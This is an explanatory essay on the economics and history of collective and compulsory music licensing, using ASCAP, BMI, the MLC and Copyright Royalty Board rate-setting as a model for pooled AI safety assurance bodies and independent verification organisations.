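# Collective licensing as a model for shared AI safety compliance

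## What is collective licensing, and why compare it with AI safety checks?

In collective licensing, many rights owners let one organisation give permission for all of them, at one price, to anyone who wants to use what they own. The best-known case is music, where songwriters have licensed their work this way for more than a century. Courts, economists and legislators have argued over the results for nearly as long.

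Commercial radio stations in the United States use collective licensing. A station plays thousands of songs a year, and the owners of each one, usually its writers or their publisher, have the exclusive right to authorise its public performance. If the station plays a song without permission, it risks damages of up to $150,000 for that song, as the Radio Music License Committee and Motion Picture Association (2025), which represent stations and film studios, told the US Copyright Office. The station buys a licence from Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) instead of asking each owner for permission. BMI's catalogue has more than 22.4 million songs by its own count. Music Business Worldwide's *BMI royalty rate from terrestrial US radio is rising by nearly 24%* puts the price at 2.20% of gross revenue for 2026 to 2029, on terms that cover 8,895 commercial stations. A station that takes in $1 million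 a year therefore owes roughly $22,000 before discounts, however many BMI songs it plays.

In practice the station needs more than one such licence. BMI's catalogue leaves out songs that belong to its rivals, ASCAP (the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers), SESAC and Global Music Rights. Co-writers of a single song sometimes sign with different organisations, any of which can then block the station from playing it. So the station signs about four agreements instead of the thousands it might have needed. In comments collected by the U.S. Copyright Office (2025), broadcasters complained that each new organisation adds a bill without adding any music, and the songwriters' side replied that a choice of representatives is worth the extra cost.

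### Societies, licences and pools

BMI is a collecting society, a body that licenses many owners' copyrights together, collects the fees and divides them among the owners. WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), a handbook from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, traces the fully developed form to a dispute at a Paris restaurant. In 1847 the composers Paul Henrion and Victor Parizot and the writer Ernest Bourget objected that the orchestra at the Ambassadeurs was performing their work without anyone paying them. They ate there, refused to pay for the meal, and won in court. But suing one restaurant did little about all the others, and American composers had the same difficulty. In 1914 Victor Herbert and a handful of colleagues founded ASCAP because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *BMI v. CBS* (1979), so many people performed music for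 profit, and most performances were so fleeting, that individual owners could not bargain with the users or even detect them.

The station buys a blanket licence, which covers everything in a collecting society's catalogue for one fee. This also means that songwriters who might have undercut one another sell at a common price. The US government sued ASCAP and BMI over this in 1941, and both now operate under court-supervised settlements that require them to license anyone who asks. If a society and a user cannot agree on the fee, a federal district court, acting as a "rate court", sets it.

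A compulsory licence is a legal right to use a work for a set fee without the owner's consent. The same station relies on one when it streams its programmes online. American law treats a song and its recording as separate works. The Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* (2025) explains that a station broadcasting over the air pays nothing to the performers and record labels behind the recording. When the station streams the programme, it has to pay them, but it does not need their permission because Congress has already granted it. A government body called the Copyright Royalty Board sets the rate.

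Patent holders can license collectively through a patent pool, usually because a manufacturer needs all of their patents to make one product. According to the textbook chapter *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation*, makers of DVD players and discs would have needed ten separate licences, but two pools reduced that to two. A pool can split its income by the number of patents each member contributes. In the chapter's example, a pool of 100 patents earns $200, and members who contributed 15, 35 and 50 patents receive $30, $70 and $100. Other pools divide the money equally or by the value of each patent. WIPO warns that a pool may harm competition if it contains patents that are substitutes for each other, because their owners would otherwise compete for the manufacturer's business.

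### Transaction costs

All of these arrangements address transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing, as distinct from the price paid. Suppose a station would pay up to $5 to play a song and the writer would accept $1. A deal at $3 would benefit both, but it won't happen if finding the writer and settling the terms takes $40 worth of time. The station will either not play the song or play it without permission, often without being caught. *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property* (Besen and Kirby, 1989) uses these costs to explain why collecting societies exist. When each use is worth little compared with the cost of enforcing the right, owners won't collect unless they can share that cost.

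The Danish copyright scholar Schovsbo (2010), in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*, adds that the law creates much of the problem. If copyright in a recording had ended when the station bought the CD, the station could have played it without asking permission. Because the right extends to every later public performance, it creates a market that individual contracts cannot serve, at least for a user who wants "music" in general and not one particular disc. Schovsbo also points out that the economic case supports collective licensing only as a second-best solution, until someone finds a cheaper way to make the deals.

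### Three ways to protect a right

Later arguments about compulsory licences and about AI depend on a distinction that Calabresi and Melamed (1972) drew in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They began with what they called an entitlement, the law's decision about who prevails when two people's interests conflict, such as when one neighbour wants to make noise and another wants silence. The state must also decide how to protect that entitlement. They describe three ways to do so and illustrate all three with a house belonging to a man they call Taney.

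Under a property rule, others may take the entitlement only with the holder's consent. If Marshall wants Taney's house, he has to buy it, and Taney may name any price or refuse to sell.

Under a liability rule, others may take the entitlement without the owner's consent if they pay a price set by someone other than the owner. For example, a government that needs land for a road can take Taney's house by eminent domain (compulsory purchase). Taney receives the house's official valuation, even if he would have refused to sell for less than double that amount.

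An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even when both buyer and seller are willing. For example, Taney cannot legally sell the house while he is drunk. A vote is a purer example because no citizen may sell one.

Under a property rule, the state decides who owns the house and leaves the price to the parties, while under a liability rule it must also set the price, and it can get the price wrong. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) gives the standard argument for a liability rule, which is that it is faster because a person who values the thing more than its holder does can take it and pay without negotiating first. This matters most where negotiation is expensive.

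Copyright is a property rule, and a compulsory licence turns it into a liability rule by statute. Voluntary collecting societies are harder to classify. Schovsbo argues that they have much the same effect as a compulsory licence, because a songwriter who joins one gives up the power to refuse a particular user in return for a share of the fees. The WIPO handbook says instead that a properly functioning society can preserve the owners' exclusive rights, which they exercise indirectly through it. Schovsbo's view fits ASCAP and BMI better. Their settlements require them to license every applicant and let a judge set the price if the parties disagree, so a member cannot use the society to keep a song off a station that is willing to pay. Global Music Rights has no such settlement and is closer to the handbook's description. Unlike a compulsory licence, though, ASCAP and BMI cover only songwriters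 who chose to join.

### The AI problem

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a different kind of request, for evidence that their models are safe enough to release, insure or buy. Much of that evidence comes from safety evaluations, which test what dangerous things a model can or will do, or how well its safeguards hold. One evaluation might measure how much a model helps a novice trying to make a pathogen. In another, skilled testers might try to prompt the model into answering requests it would normally refuse.

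A US state, the federal government and the European Union may all ask for evidence about the same model at once. So may an insurer pricing the developer's liability, or a bank deciding whether to let the model near its customers' accounts. If each wants its own tests in its own format, the developer does similar work several times. This duplication may do more harm to safety testing than to the developer, because skilled evaluators are scarce and those repeating a colleague's test have less time to examine other dangers.

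The obvious remedy, similar to the radio station's, is a pooled assurance body, an organisation that checks the safety of several developers' models or practices so that many others can rely on the result. One examination of a model could then serve the state, the insurer and the bank. The question is whether such bodies would bring the savings of collective licensing, its faults, or both. Those faults are serious. Collecting societies have protected established firms from newcomers, and the members who controlled the societies have often run them for their own benefit.

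The comparison needs care because licensing societies and AI evaluators sell different things. A station pays BMI for the right to play songs, whereas a developer pays an evaluator for an examination, which gives it no right to harm anyone. The people each system is meant to protect are also involved differently. Songwriters belong to the society and receive royalty statements. The public bears the risk from an unsafe model but neither buys nor sells the check, and may learn that it was lax only after something has gone wrong.

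Calabresi and Melamed's rules still apply, with public safety as the entitlement. A law that lets a company release a model but makes it pay for any resulting damage is a liability rule. A law that forbids releasing a model that fails a test, whatever the company offers to pay, is closer to an inalienability rule. A pure property rule would require the developer to get consent from everyone at risk, which is hardly practical.

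Music licensing also operates on a larger scale, with thousands of stations and far more songwriters, while frontier AI has a few developers and a modest number of bodies asking them questions. Any saving would have to come mainly from making each check less expensive, since there are few separate deals to replace.

Copyright lawyers and economists have studied collecting societies for decades, using court records and published fees. Writing on AI evaluation is much newer and comes mostly from AI researchers, policy specialists and legislators. Combining these two literatures means arguing by analogy, and the analogy can fail wherever the institutions differ.

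### A developers' consortium and a licensed checker

A pooled assurance body could take either of two forms, and the record of collective licensing bears differently on each.

In a developers' consortium, the companies set up the body, pay for it, sit on its board and agree among themselves which tests to run. It is most like a patent pool or a licensing society governed by its members. According to Music Business Worldwide, broadcasters both owned the music licensing body BMI and bought licences from it for most of its history, until it became a for-profit business in 2022 and announced its sale to a private equity firm in 2023. A consortium of AI developers would likewise be owned by the companies subject to its terms.

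A licensed checker gets its authority from outside the industry. Such a checker is now called an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI developers or their models. California's SB 813 provides for these bodies, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A California State Senate press release describes a voluntary scheme that is run under the state's Government Operations Agency and sets requirements for the organisations' expertise. A rough equivalent in copyright is SoundExchange, a nonprofit that the Copyright Royalty Board designates to handle royalties for recordings streamed online.

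The practical difference between a consortium and an IVO is who can discipline it. Developers who dislike a consortium's findings can use their board votes to change its tests or replace its managers. They have no vote over an IVO, and a government that has designated one can set conditions for keeping the designation. An IVO may still depend on developers for fees and access to their models, and under a voluntary scheme a developer can decline to hire it.

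## How does a collecting society make permission cheaper?

A collecting society saves money by reusing two contracts. Every songwriter who joins signs one, and every station or bar that wants music signs the other, so songwriters never have to deal with stations or bars directly. The society then has to work out which songs they played and who should get the money.

### From membership to royalty payment

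ASCAP's *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025), a filing with the US Copyright Office, describes the society's own process. A songwriter who joins ASCAP gives it a non-exclusive right to license public performances, so the songwriter can still make a separate deal with a particular user. Some societies in other countries require members to assign the right outright. New ASCAP members also register each song, with its title, writers, publishers and their shares.

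Users get permission through a blanket licence. ASCAP's covers unlimited performances of more than 20 million works. It includes songs that members write while the licence is running, and foreign songs covered by ASCAP's agreements with nearly 100 societies abroad. A bar band can therefore take a request without anyone checking who owns the song. Playing fewer ASCAP songs saves the bar no money unless it drops them all. According to ASCAP, some radio stations, local television stations and background music suppliers use public databases to avoid a society's entire catalogue.

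For large industries, ASCAP negotiates the fee with a committee that represents the users. Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* describes a confidential multi-year deal with the radio stations' committee that raised the headline rate for over-the-air broadcasts. Sometimes the users must then divide the fee among themselves. The Television Music License Committee gives each local market a share of the industry-wide fee based on its number of television households, then splits that share among the market's stations according to viewing.

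ASCAP tracks performances in three ways and chooses among them by cost. It takes a census, counting every performance, where the data are cheap relative to the fees, as with streaming services that send electronic lists of what they played. Where a full count would cost too much, it takes a statistical sample across regions, times of day and types of user. It divides the fees from most bars, shops, gyms and roller rinks using what other media played as a proxy.

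Each performance earns credits, and within a medium an unknown writer's song earns the same base credit as a hit. Suppose radio stations pay $50 million, running costs take 10%, and the surveys record 9 million credits. Each credit is then worth $5, and a song with 400 credits earns $2,000 for its writers and publishers. ASCAP pays only if it can match the reported performance to a registered song, and it holds back direct deposits until they exceed $1.

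The proxy method is cheap because it is imprecise, so a club's fee may go to songwriters whose work nobody played there. In comments that the U.S. Copyright Office summarised, independent venues cited an unpublished study in which performers at small venues had written 94% of the songs they played, and many of those performers belonged to no society. ASCAP lets its members report their own concerts and collect royalties for them, but this doesn't help performers who never joined.

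ASCAP collected $1.945 billion in 2025 and had $1.759 billion of it available for members, so its overhead was about 10% (Cantrell, 2026, *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.945 Billion In Revenue*). PRS for Music, a British society, had net revenue of £1.24 billion in 2025, with costs of 8.1% of that revenue (down from 9.6% a year earlier), and paid out £1.07 billion (PRS for Music, *Annual Report and Financial Statements*, 2025). PPL, which licenses recordings in Britain, had revenue of £315.3 million and costs of 13.1%. The mix of customers accounts for some of the variation in costs. In the Copyright Office's 2014 study, ASCAP explained that bars, nightclubs and concerts cost more to license than users that require less labour.

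These ratios leave out some of the work. Towse (2012), in *Economics of Copyright Collecting Societies and Digital Rights*, points out that owners register songs in their own time and that some users have to report what they play. A low ratio also doesn't measure the saving, because that depends on what the same permissions would have cost without the society.

### Owners who build their own liability rule

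American songwriters entered this arrangement without a statute forcing them to. *Contracting into liability rules* (Merges, 1996) explains why owners create such bodies for themselves. When exclusive rights are strong, nobody can use a work without a deal. "Repeat players", who deal with each other repeatedly, face the same bargaining costs each time, so they gain by investing in a standing organisation that adopts rules and procedures for pricing members' rights. Merges found this pattern in ASCAP and BMI, and in the patent pools of the car and aircraft industries.

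The outcome resembles Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, except that people who know the trade, rather than a legislature, set the price. Merges used the argument to oppose a compulsory licence, proposed at the time, for the digital content that multimedia producers needed. He argued that if Congress left the exclusive rights alone, the industry would build its own institutions, as it had already begun to do.

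ASCAP fits this account better in how it distributes fees than in how it sets them. Members elect 12 writers and 12 publishers from their own ranks to the board, which decides how to divide the fees. The members' experts have less control over what users pay, because a rate court judge can overrule them.

Many scholars concluded from Merges that property rules are safer because mistakes are easier to undo. On this view, parties can bargain away a veto that blocks useful deals, but everyone is stuck with a wrong price set by a court or legislature. Lemley (2012), in *Contracting Around Liability Rules*, argued that parties can bargain around the price too. If a statute lets anyone use a song for 10 cents, a streaming service and a publisher who both prefer 8 cents with quicker payment can agree to that instead. Lemley found that owners and users of intellectual property do make such deals.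 García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* adds deals in which owners subject to a statutory price obtained more protection by contract than the law gave them, sometimes including the power to refuse permission.

Lemley claimed only that this removes one reason for thinking property rules must be better than liability rules, not that it makes liability rules better. Farrell (2009) also weakens the case for property rules, arguing in *Intellectual Property as a Bargaining Environment* that bargaining under exclusive rights generally falls short of full efficiency and may be especially difficult when the parties need complex arrangements.

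Merges's evidence is also limited because he surveyed only organisations that exist. Failed attempts are hard to study because they left no organisation to survey and the market never developed. His cases show that repeat players can build a private liability rule, but not how often they succeed. A contract can fix a bad rule of either kind only if the parties can find each other and bargain at reasonable cost, which is easier for a large publisher and a streaming service than for a songwriter and several thousand bars.

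### Counting the contracts

How much a collecting society saves depends on how many deals users need. Suppose there are 500 users and 2,000 owners, and each contract costs $50 to arrange. If every user needs permission from every owner, separate dealing takes 500 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 contracts, which cost $50 million. If each user and each owner instead signs once with a society, there are 2,500 contracts, which cost $125,000.

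| Owners each user needs | Separate contracts | Their cost | Cost through one society | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000,000 | $50,000,000 | $125,000 | $49,875,000 |
| 40 | 20,000 | $1,000,000 | $125,000 | $875,000 |
| 5 | 2,500 | $125,000 | $125,000 | None |

If each user needs permission from only 40 owners, the saving falls by more than 98%. At five owners it disappears. The table also overstates the saving because it leaves out the cost of running the society. At ASCAP's overhead of 10%, a society that collected $8.75 million, or $17,500 per user, would spend $875,000 a year, which would use up the whole saving in the middle row. Some of that spending would replace monitoring and legal work that the owners would otherwise pay for, so the true saving lies somewhere between the figures with and without overhead.

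A radio station with a broad playlist belongs near the top of the table, and a theatre that stages a few musicals a year near the bottom. AI developers seem more like the theatre because they answer to few bodies.

### Are the savings real?

Ariel Katz, a law professor at the University of Toronto, thinks economists and courts have been too quick to assume that the top row applies. In *Is Collective Administration of Copyrights Justified by the Economic Literature?* he summarises two of his earlier articles on performing rights societies. In the first, he argued that the societies' cost savings are "usually simply assumed" and that less restrictive arrangements could often achieve the same savings. For instance, owners might share the cost of monitoring while each set its own price. In the second, he argued that digital technology further weakens the case for the societies by making individual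 deals cheaper.

The US Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* says that blanket licences have proven more efficient than licensing and enforcement song by song. That is surely true, but song-by-song licensing is the most expensive alternative. A station could also license a publisher's whole catalogue or go through a commercial intermediary. Besen and Kirby had already recommended in 1989 that collective administration be used only where owners cannot deal with infringement individually.

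The example illustrates the digital half of the objection. Suppose software can find an owner, agree a price and record the use for $2 instead of $50. In the 40-owner case, separate contracts would then cost $40,000 and the society's contracts would cost $5,000. The society would save at most $35,000, which would hardly pay for one employee.

The usual reply is that each deal is cheaper but many more are needed. Handke and Watt (2025), in *Essential Economics of Collective Copyright Management in the Twenty-First Century*, accept that digital technology has probably lowered the average cost of a deal, but say that licensing markets have become more complex and need more deals in total. Towse explains that a record company used to clear the rights in a CD before selling it, and the buyer needed nothing more, but an online service needs further permissions for the same music, sometimes for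 each use. If the 20,000 contracts in the example became a million, they would cost $2 million even at $2 each.

Software may also not solve the hardest problem, which is finding out who owns a work. Even a system that records every play of a song needs a reliable list of the song's owners. Hansen and Schmidt-Bischoffshausen (2007), in *Economic functions of collecting societies*, expected users to still face search costs with digital rights management, the technology that tracks and restricts copying.

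Towse cites a 2012 estimate that a service offering more than a million titles in several European countries could spend up to €260,000 on finding owners and agreeing terms, with talks lasting up to two years. She advises caution about the figure, and it supports both Katz and his critics. Some of the expense came from dealing with a separate collecting society in each country, and some from long negotiations with the large labels and publishers, which controlled 75% of the market.

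Collecting societies have adopted the new technology themselves. PRS for Music processes tens of trillions of lines of usage data, and it has cut its administration rate on streaming royalties from several countries by a fifth, to 8%. This shows that digital tools make the work cheaper, but not that a society can do it most cheaply, because a competitor could buy similar tools.

Handke and Watt report little sign that technology has made societies obsolete, but they also say that systematic empirical research is scarce. The societies' survival is weak evidence that they still reduce costs, because a society with market power can last long after its cost advantage has gone, and others exist because of legislation. The MLC, for example, administers a blanket licence for streaming under a 2018 Act of Congress and has data on more than 54 million songs (Music Business Worldwide, *US Register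 of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*). Katz has the stronger argument about what has been measured, but his critics plausibly explain why the saving persists, at least for users who need a very large and changing catalogue.

Watt (2015), in *Copyright Collectives and Contracts*, defends collecting societies on grounds that would hold even if deals cost nothing. Songwriting income is unpredictable, and owners who pool it can share the risk. Suppose two writers each have an independent 50% chance of earning $100,000 and otherwise earn nothing. If they agree to split their earnings equally, each writer's chance of earning nothing falls to 25%, while the average stays at $50,000. Watt also finds gains from licensing only the complete catalogue instead of parts of it, at least in the society's profit, though that doesn't necessarily benefit users.

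How much risk a society removes depends on how it divides the money. ASCAP pays by performance, so a songwriter whose music goes out of fashion still loses income. It protects members better against the dangers listed in *Efficient allocation of risk as an economic function of Collecting Societies* (Pérez Gómez Tétrel, 2007), which are bad contract terms, users who don't pay, the expense of suing them and infringements that go unnoticed. If one nightclub defaults, a million members each lose a tiny amount. Users also run less risk of paying the wrong person.

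### How large should a society be?

Before they can license anything, collecting societies must spend heavily on databases of works, owners and users. Once these exist, adding another song costs very little. Towse therefore treats the societies as natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than two. The same fixed costs make departures expensive. ASCAP warned in the 2014 study that if members withdrew, its expenses would not fall to match, and the remaining members would have to cover them.

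Besen, Kirby and Salop (1992), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Collectives*, asked when one society is efficient and who should be able to join it. They gave two motives for forming a society, which are to lower administrative costs and to gain market power by setting prices together. A single society makes sense when administration is expensive relative to the market, but several may compete when it is cheap. The result also depends on whether existing members can turn newcomers away (closed membership) or must accept everyone who qualifies (open membership).

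The numbers in this example are invented. A society costs $64,000 a year to run and divides the rest of its income equally among its writers. Each writer spends $20,000 worth of time a year writing songs. Users will pay $39,000 for the first writer's songs, and each additional writer adds $2,000 less than the one before, because users already have more to choose from.

With eight members, fees come to $256,000 and each member receives $24,000. A ninth member's songs would add $23,000 in fees for $20,000 worth of work, so they are worth having. But the eight have a reason to refuse, because everyone's share would drop to about $23,890. If they do refuse, the society stays too small. Members of a consortium of AI developers that shared a limited supply of skilled evaluators could have the same reason to keep others out.

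Open membership has the opposite problem, because it admits too many writers. Each writer's songs cost $20,000 to write, so the efficient number of members is ten. The tenth writer adds $21,000 in fees and the eleventh only $19,000. But writers will keep joining as long as an equal share covers their $20,000, which it does up to the sixteenth. The sixteenth adds just $9,000 in fees, and the rest of that writer's share comes from the other members. With sixteen members, the society has no surplus left after the cost of writing the songs.

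Paying by performance, as ASCAP does, makes this problem less severe, because a newcomer whose songs nobody plays receives nothing. It doesn't remove the problem, since a new song may be played in place of an old one. In practice, most societies are open to anyone with a published work, according to Towse, and some countries require them to be. Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025* reports that more than 80,000 people joined ASCAP that year, bringing its membership to 1.1 million.

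Writers whom a closed society rejects can start their own, but they have to pay the fixed costs again, and users need a second licence. Lower running costs make this easier. If the society in the example cost $4,000 a year to run instead of $64,000, each member would earn the most in a group of two, and many small societies could survive.

This may be happening in American music. ASCAP told the Copyright Office that technology has lowered the barriers to entry so far that a new society can sign up songwriters online without meeting them or hearing their music. It gave the example of a newcomer, Pro Music Rights. ASCAP says that when it examined that society's copyright registrations in 2018, it found millions of "musical works" that appeared to be computer-generated sounds or random titles. ASCAP is a competitor and has an interest in telling this story, but a user who receives a bill from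 a new society does have to find out whether the bill covers any music.

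## What changes when the law makes the licence compulsory?

A songwriter can refuse to join ASCAP but cannot opt out of a compulsory licence. The United States has had such a licence for "mechanical" reproduction since 1909. The term then meant punching a song into a player-piano roll or pressing it onto a record, and it now also covers streaming. A streaming service therefore needs two permissions for each song: one to perform it, usually from a society such as ASCAP, and one to reproduce it.

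### Piano rolls and the two-cent rate

In the early 1900s most piano-roll makers paid songwriters nothing, because American courts had held that a perforated roll was not a copy of the song. According to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), the Aeolian Company, a maker of player pianos, signed contracts in 1902 with many of the major music publishers for their roll rights, in case a court found that such rights existed. In return it paid for a lawsuit to test the question, spending $50,000 on legal fees. Because the contracts were exclusive, Aeolian's competitors would lose access to much of the popular music of the day if the songwriters won.

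Those competitors complained to Congress in June 1906. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) recounts how John J. O'Connell, who represented several New York player-piano makers, warned that a new right over rolls would hand the business to one company. His clients were willing to pay composers if every manufacturer could pay to use the music. Aeolian replied in a pamphlet that it had not signed up all popular music and that its contracts did not cover sound recordings, but it did not really dispute that it would dominate piano rolls.

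After Aeolian's side lost in the Supreme Court in 1908, Congress had to decide whether to create the right and on what conditions. Senator Reed Smoot, who chaired the Senate's patents committee, suggested that the interested groups agree on a bill. Representatives of the songwriters, piano makers and phonograph companies all accepted a universal royalty. The songwriters and piano makers also accepted a rate of two cents, but the phonograph companies thought it too high for cheap records. Under the 1909 Act, once an owner had allowed one mechanical reproduction of a song, anyone else could make a similar use of it for a royalty that Congress set at two cents per roll or record manufactured.

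The licence solved the problem O'Connell had described. A rival could now use any song Aeolian had put on a roll, so Aeolian's exclusive contracts lost most of their value. A compulsory licence can therefore help new competitors, at least where an established firm would otherwise buy up the permissions they need.

The royalty was less well designed. Two cents was then about 5% of what a manufacturer charged. One of the rejected bills would have set the royalty at 5% of the manufacturer's receipts, so it would have risen with prices. Congress chose the flat amount and did not change it until 1 January 1978. The official consumer price index begins in 1913, so the table leaves out the licence's first few years.

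| Date | Consumer price index | Royalty per song | Royalty needed to match two cents in January 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1913 | 9.8 | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| January 1978, before the increase | 62.5 | 2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| January 1978, after the increase | 62.5 | 2.75 cents | 12.8 cents |
| 2027 (index for October 2026) | 337.5 | 13.6 cents | 68.9 cents |

By 1978 the two-cent royalty had lost 84% of its purchasing power. The increase that year, to 2.75 cents or half a cent per minute of playing time, restored only a small part of that loss. The last row uses the rate and index in Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). The royalty for physical records and downloads now adjusts annually for inflation, but at 13.6 cents it is still worth only about a fifth of the early royalty. The index tracks consumer prices in general, and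 a royalty of 5% of record prices might have done better or worse.

Few record companies used the formal licence, which required them to serve notice on the owner and file a copy with the Copyright Office. They negotiated privately, but the two cents still acted as a ceiling, as Peters (2004) told Congress in *Statement of Marybeth Peters* when she was Register of Copyrights, the head of that office. A record company had no reason to pay three cents for something it could take for two. Lemley is right that parties can bargain around a legal price, but in this market they could usually bargain only downwards. Record companies put reduced royalties into the recording contracts of singers who wrote their own songs, a practice Congress restricted for digital sales in 1995.

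When the Register proposed ending the compulsory licence in 1961, even songwriters and publishers opposed the idea, because they had grown used to the licence and feared disruption. The argument shifted to the rate, which the House Judiciary Committee was still describing as too low in 1976.

### How the Copyright Royalty Board sets a price

Congress used to set the price itself but has given the job to three Copyright Royalty Judges, who make up the Copyright Royalty Board in the Library of Congress. Since 2018 they have had to set mechanical rates at what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to in a free market. Before that, they had to balance several policy aims, including a fair return to the owner and little disruption to the industry.

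The newer standard is harder to apply than it sounds, because American buyers and sellers have not bargained over mechanical rights in a free market since 1909. Any private deal an expert offers as evidence may reflect the statutory rate that the judges are supposed to set. The experts have to adjust for this or look to markets without a compulsory licence, and each side prefers the comparison that favours it.

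Anyone with a significant interest in the rate can petition to take part. In the streaming cases, the publishers' and songwriters' associations usually face the largest services. A rate normally lasts five years. Current streaming rates run through 2027. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) sets rates for online radio's use of recordings from 2026 to 2030.

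Filing a petition costs only $150, but lawyers and expert economists cost far more, and the parties sometimes have to pay them for longer than the rate lasts. The streaming rates for 2018 to 2022 became final only after the period had ended, so the services had to recalculate years of payments. They had overpaid for some of the early years and underpaid for 2021 and 2022, and owed songwriters and publishers hundreds of millions of dollars. Disputes under other compulsory licences can last even longer. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the Board's division of cable television royalties from 2014 to 2017, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations*.

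Suppose, using invented figures, that a royalty-rate case costs $8 million to fight and that winning it raises royalties by 5% for five years. A publisher that earns $400 million a year would gain $100 million and could sensibly pay for the whole case alone. A songwriter who earns $10,000 a year would gain $2,500, less than a good lawyer charges for a day or two. The songwriter has to rely on the publisher or a trade association, and either may give up something that matters to songwriters in exchange for something that matters more to publishers. A small streaming service similarly has to rely on Spotify or Amazon, since the rate they win will apply to it too.

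The parties can also settle, and the judges can then adopt the settlement as the rate for everyone. This happened in 2022 with the current streaming rates. As Music Business Worldwide explains, the publishers and services agreed that a subscription bundled with another product could pay songwriters less than a music-only subscription. Smoot's process in 1908 was similar, in that organised groups made a bargain and the law extended it to people who had not taken part in the negotiations.

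### One collective for every streaming service

The 1909 procedure was badly suited to streaming. A company that wanted to use the compulsory licence had to identify each song's owner and serve notice, which was manageable for an album of 12 songs but not for a library of several hundred thousand. It was also unclear which digital copies the licence covered. The record companies and publishers worked around these problems in 2001 with a private agreement on streaming and temporary downloads. That supports Merges's view that an industry can write its own rules, although Peters thought companies shouldn't have to depend on a private contract to use a licence the law had given them.

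In 2004 Peters told Congress that one option was a central collective to receive and divide the royalties. She warned that the collective's costs would probably come out of the royalties, and that owners whom users could already find might receive less than if they were paid directly. She also doubted that the people calling for a complete database of song ownership understood how hard it would be to build.

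In the Music Modernization Act of 2018, Congress replaced song-by-song notices with a blanket licence for streaming and downloads, and directed the Register of Copyrights to designate one collective to run it. In July 2019 the Register chose the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit. Since January 2021, services that use the licence have sent the MLC their usage data and royalties. The MLC matches recordings to songs and pays the owners if it can find them and they claim the money, even if they had never heard of the licence when the service used their work.

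The Act avoids the first of Peters's drawbacks by making the services pay the MLC's reasonable costs on top of the royalties. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2024) describes a second designated body, the Digital Licensee Coordinator, which represents the services when this charge is set. The services have paid a quarter of a billion dollars so far, according to *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from their trade association, DIMA. The MLC has distributed nearly $4 billion, so setting up and running it has cost roughly 6 cents for every dollar distributed. ASCAP's overhead is higher, but it also has to negotiate its fees and license thousands of bars.

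The MLC is the music licensing institution closest to a state-designated pooled assurance body. A statute creates the obligation, a private nonprofit does the technical work, the companies under the obligation pay for it, and a public official can replace the nonprofit. The companies that pay have no vote on the MLC's board. The Act gives the board 14 voting members, ten from music publishers and four songwriters, and the services' representative is one of three non-voting members. An AI verifier built the same way would collect fees from developers but seat people who represent the public on its board.

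Publishers control the collective with ten of its 14 votes, and the rules for choosing the collective also favour them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Designation of Music Licensing Collective and Digital Licensee Coordinator* explains that a candidate needs the endorsement of the owners with the greatest share of the licensing market. A body that the largest publishers opposed would therefore have had little chance of being chosen, even if its software was good.

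### The $424 million

The publishers' control matters most when nobody can identify a song's owner. By 2021, streaming services were holding years of royalties that they had not matched to an owner. The Act limited their liability for past infringement if they handed the money over by 15 February of that year. Twenty services transferred $424,384,787 and nine billion lines of usage data, according to The MLC's *The Mechanical Licensing Collective Receives $424 Million in Historical Unmatched Royalties*. Fair Trade Music International's *Mechanical Licensing Collective receives $424m in unmatched digital royalties* reported that Apple paid about $163 million and Spotify $152 million.

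Five years later the MLC had found owners for most of it. The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026) puts the amount matched and paid at nearly $236 million, or 59% of a total it now gives as $397 million, leaving about $161 million. The share was over 97% for songs streamed between 2008 and 2012, but only 56% for the following five years.

The MLC must hold unclaimed royalties for at least three years while it looks for the owners. Eventually it must divide what is left among the owners it has already identified, in proportion to their market share. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* schedules the first of these distributions for April 2027, covering royalties from January 2021, the first month of the blanket licence. Less than $7 million remains from that month. The MLC plans to deal with royalties from before the blanket licence later.

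The rule gets the money out of storage, but it also gives the largest publishers a reason to search less thoroughly for the songs' owners. If the remaining $161 million were divided this way, a publisher with a quarter of the market would receive about $40 million for songs that it mostly didn't own, and it might also have a seat on the board that oversees the search. The MLC's continued matching is evidence against outright neglect, and publishers would save nothing by ending the search because the services pay for it, but the conflict of interest remains. Castle, in *What the $424M MLC royalty 'black box' means for musicians*, blamed the conflict on how the Act was written. Lobbyists for what Senate staff called "the parties" had drafted the terms, and those parties did not include ordinary songwriters.

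### Can the government replace the collective?

The Register must review the MLC's designation every five years. The first review began in January 2024, drew more than 60 public comments and ended on 3 June 2026, when the Register continued the designation. Music Business Worldwide reports that the Copyright Office called the blanket licence "a great success" but recommended that the MLC improve its database tools, disclose its match rates more fully and be more open about how it invests the money it holds. The MLC now matches about 92% of royalties, according to PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026).

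Critics wanted the MLC examined more closely. The Artist Rights Institute's *Summary of ex parte meeting regarding Redesignation of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2025) complained that the MLC had matched single recordings to between 18 and 100 different songs, even when the recording was not a medley. A high match rate can hide such errors, because a wrong match counts the same as a right one until somebody checks it. An AI verifier that reported how many models it had examined, without evidence that the examinations caught any problems, would raise the same doubt.

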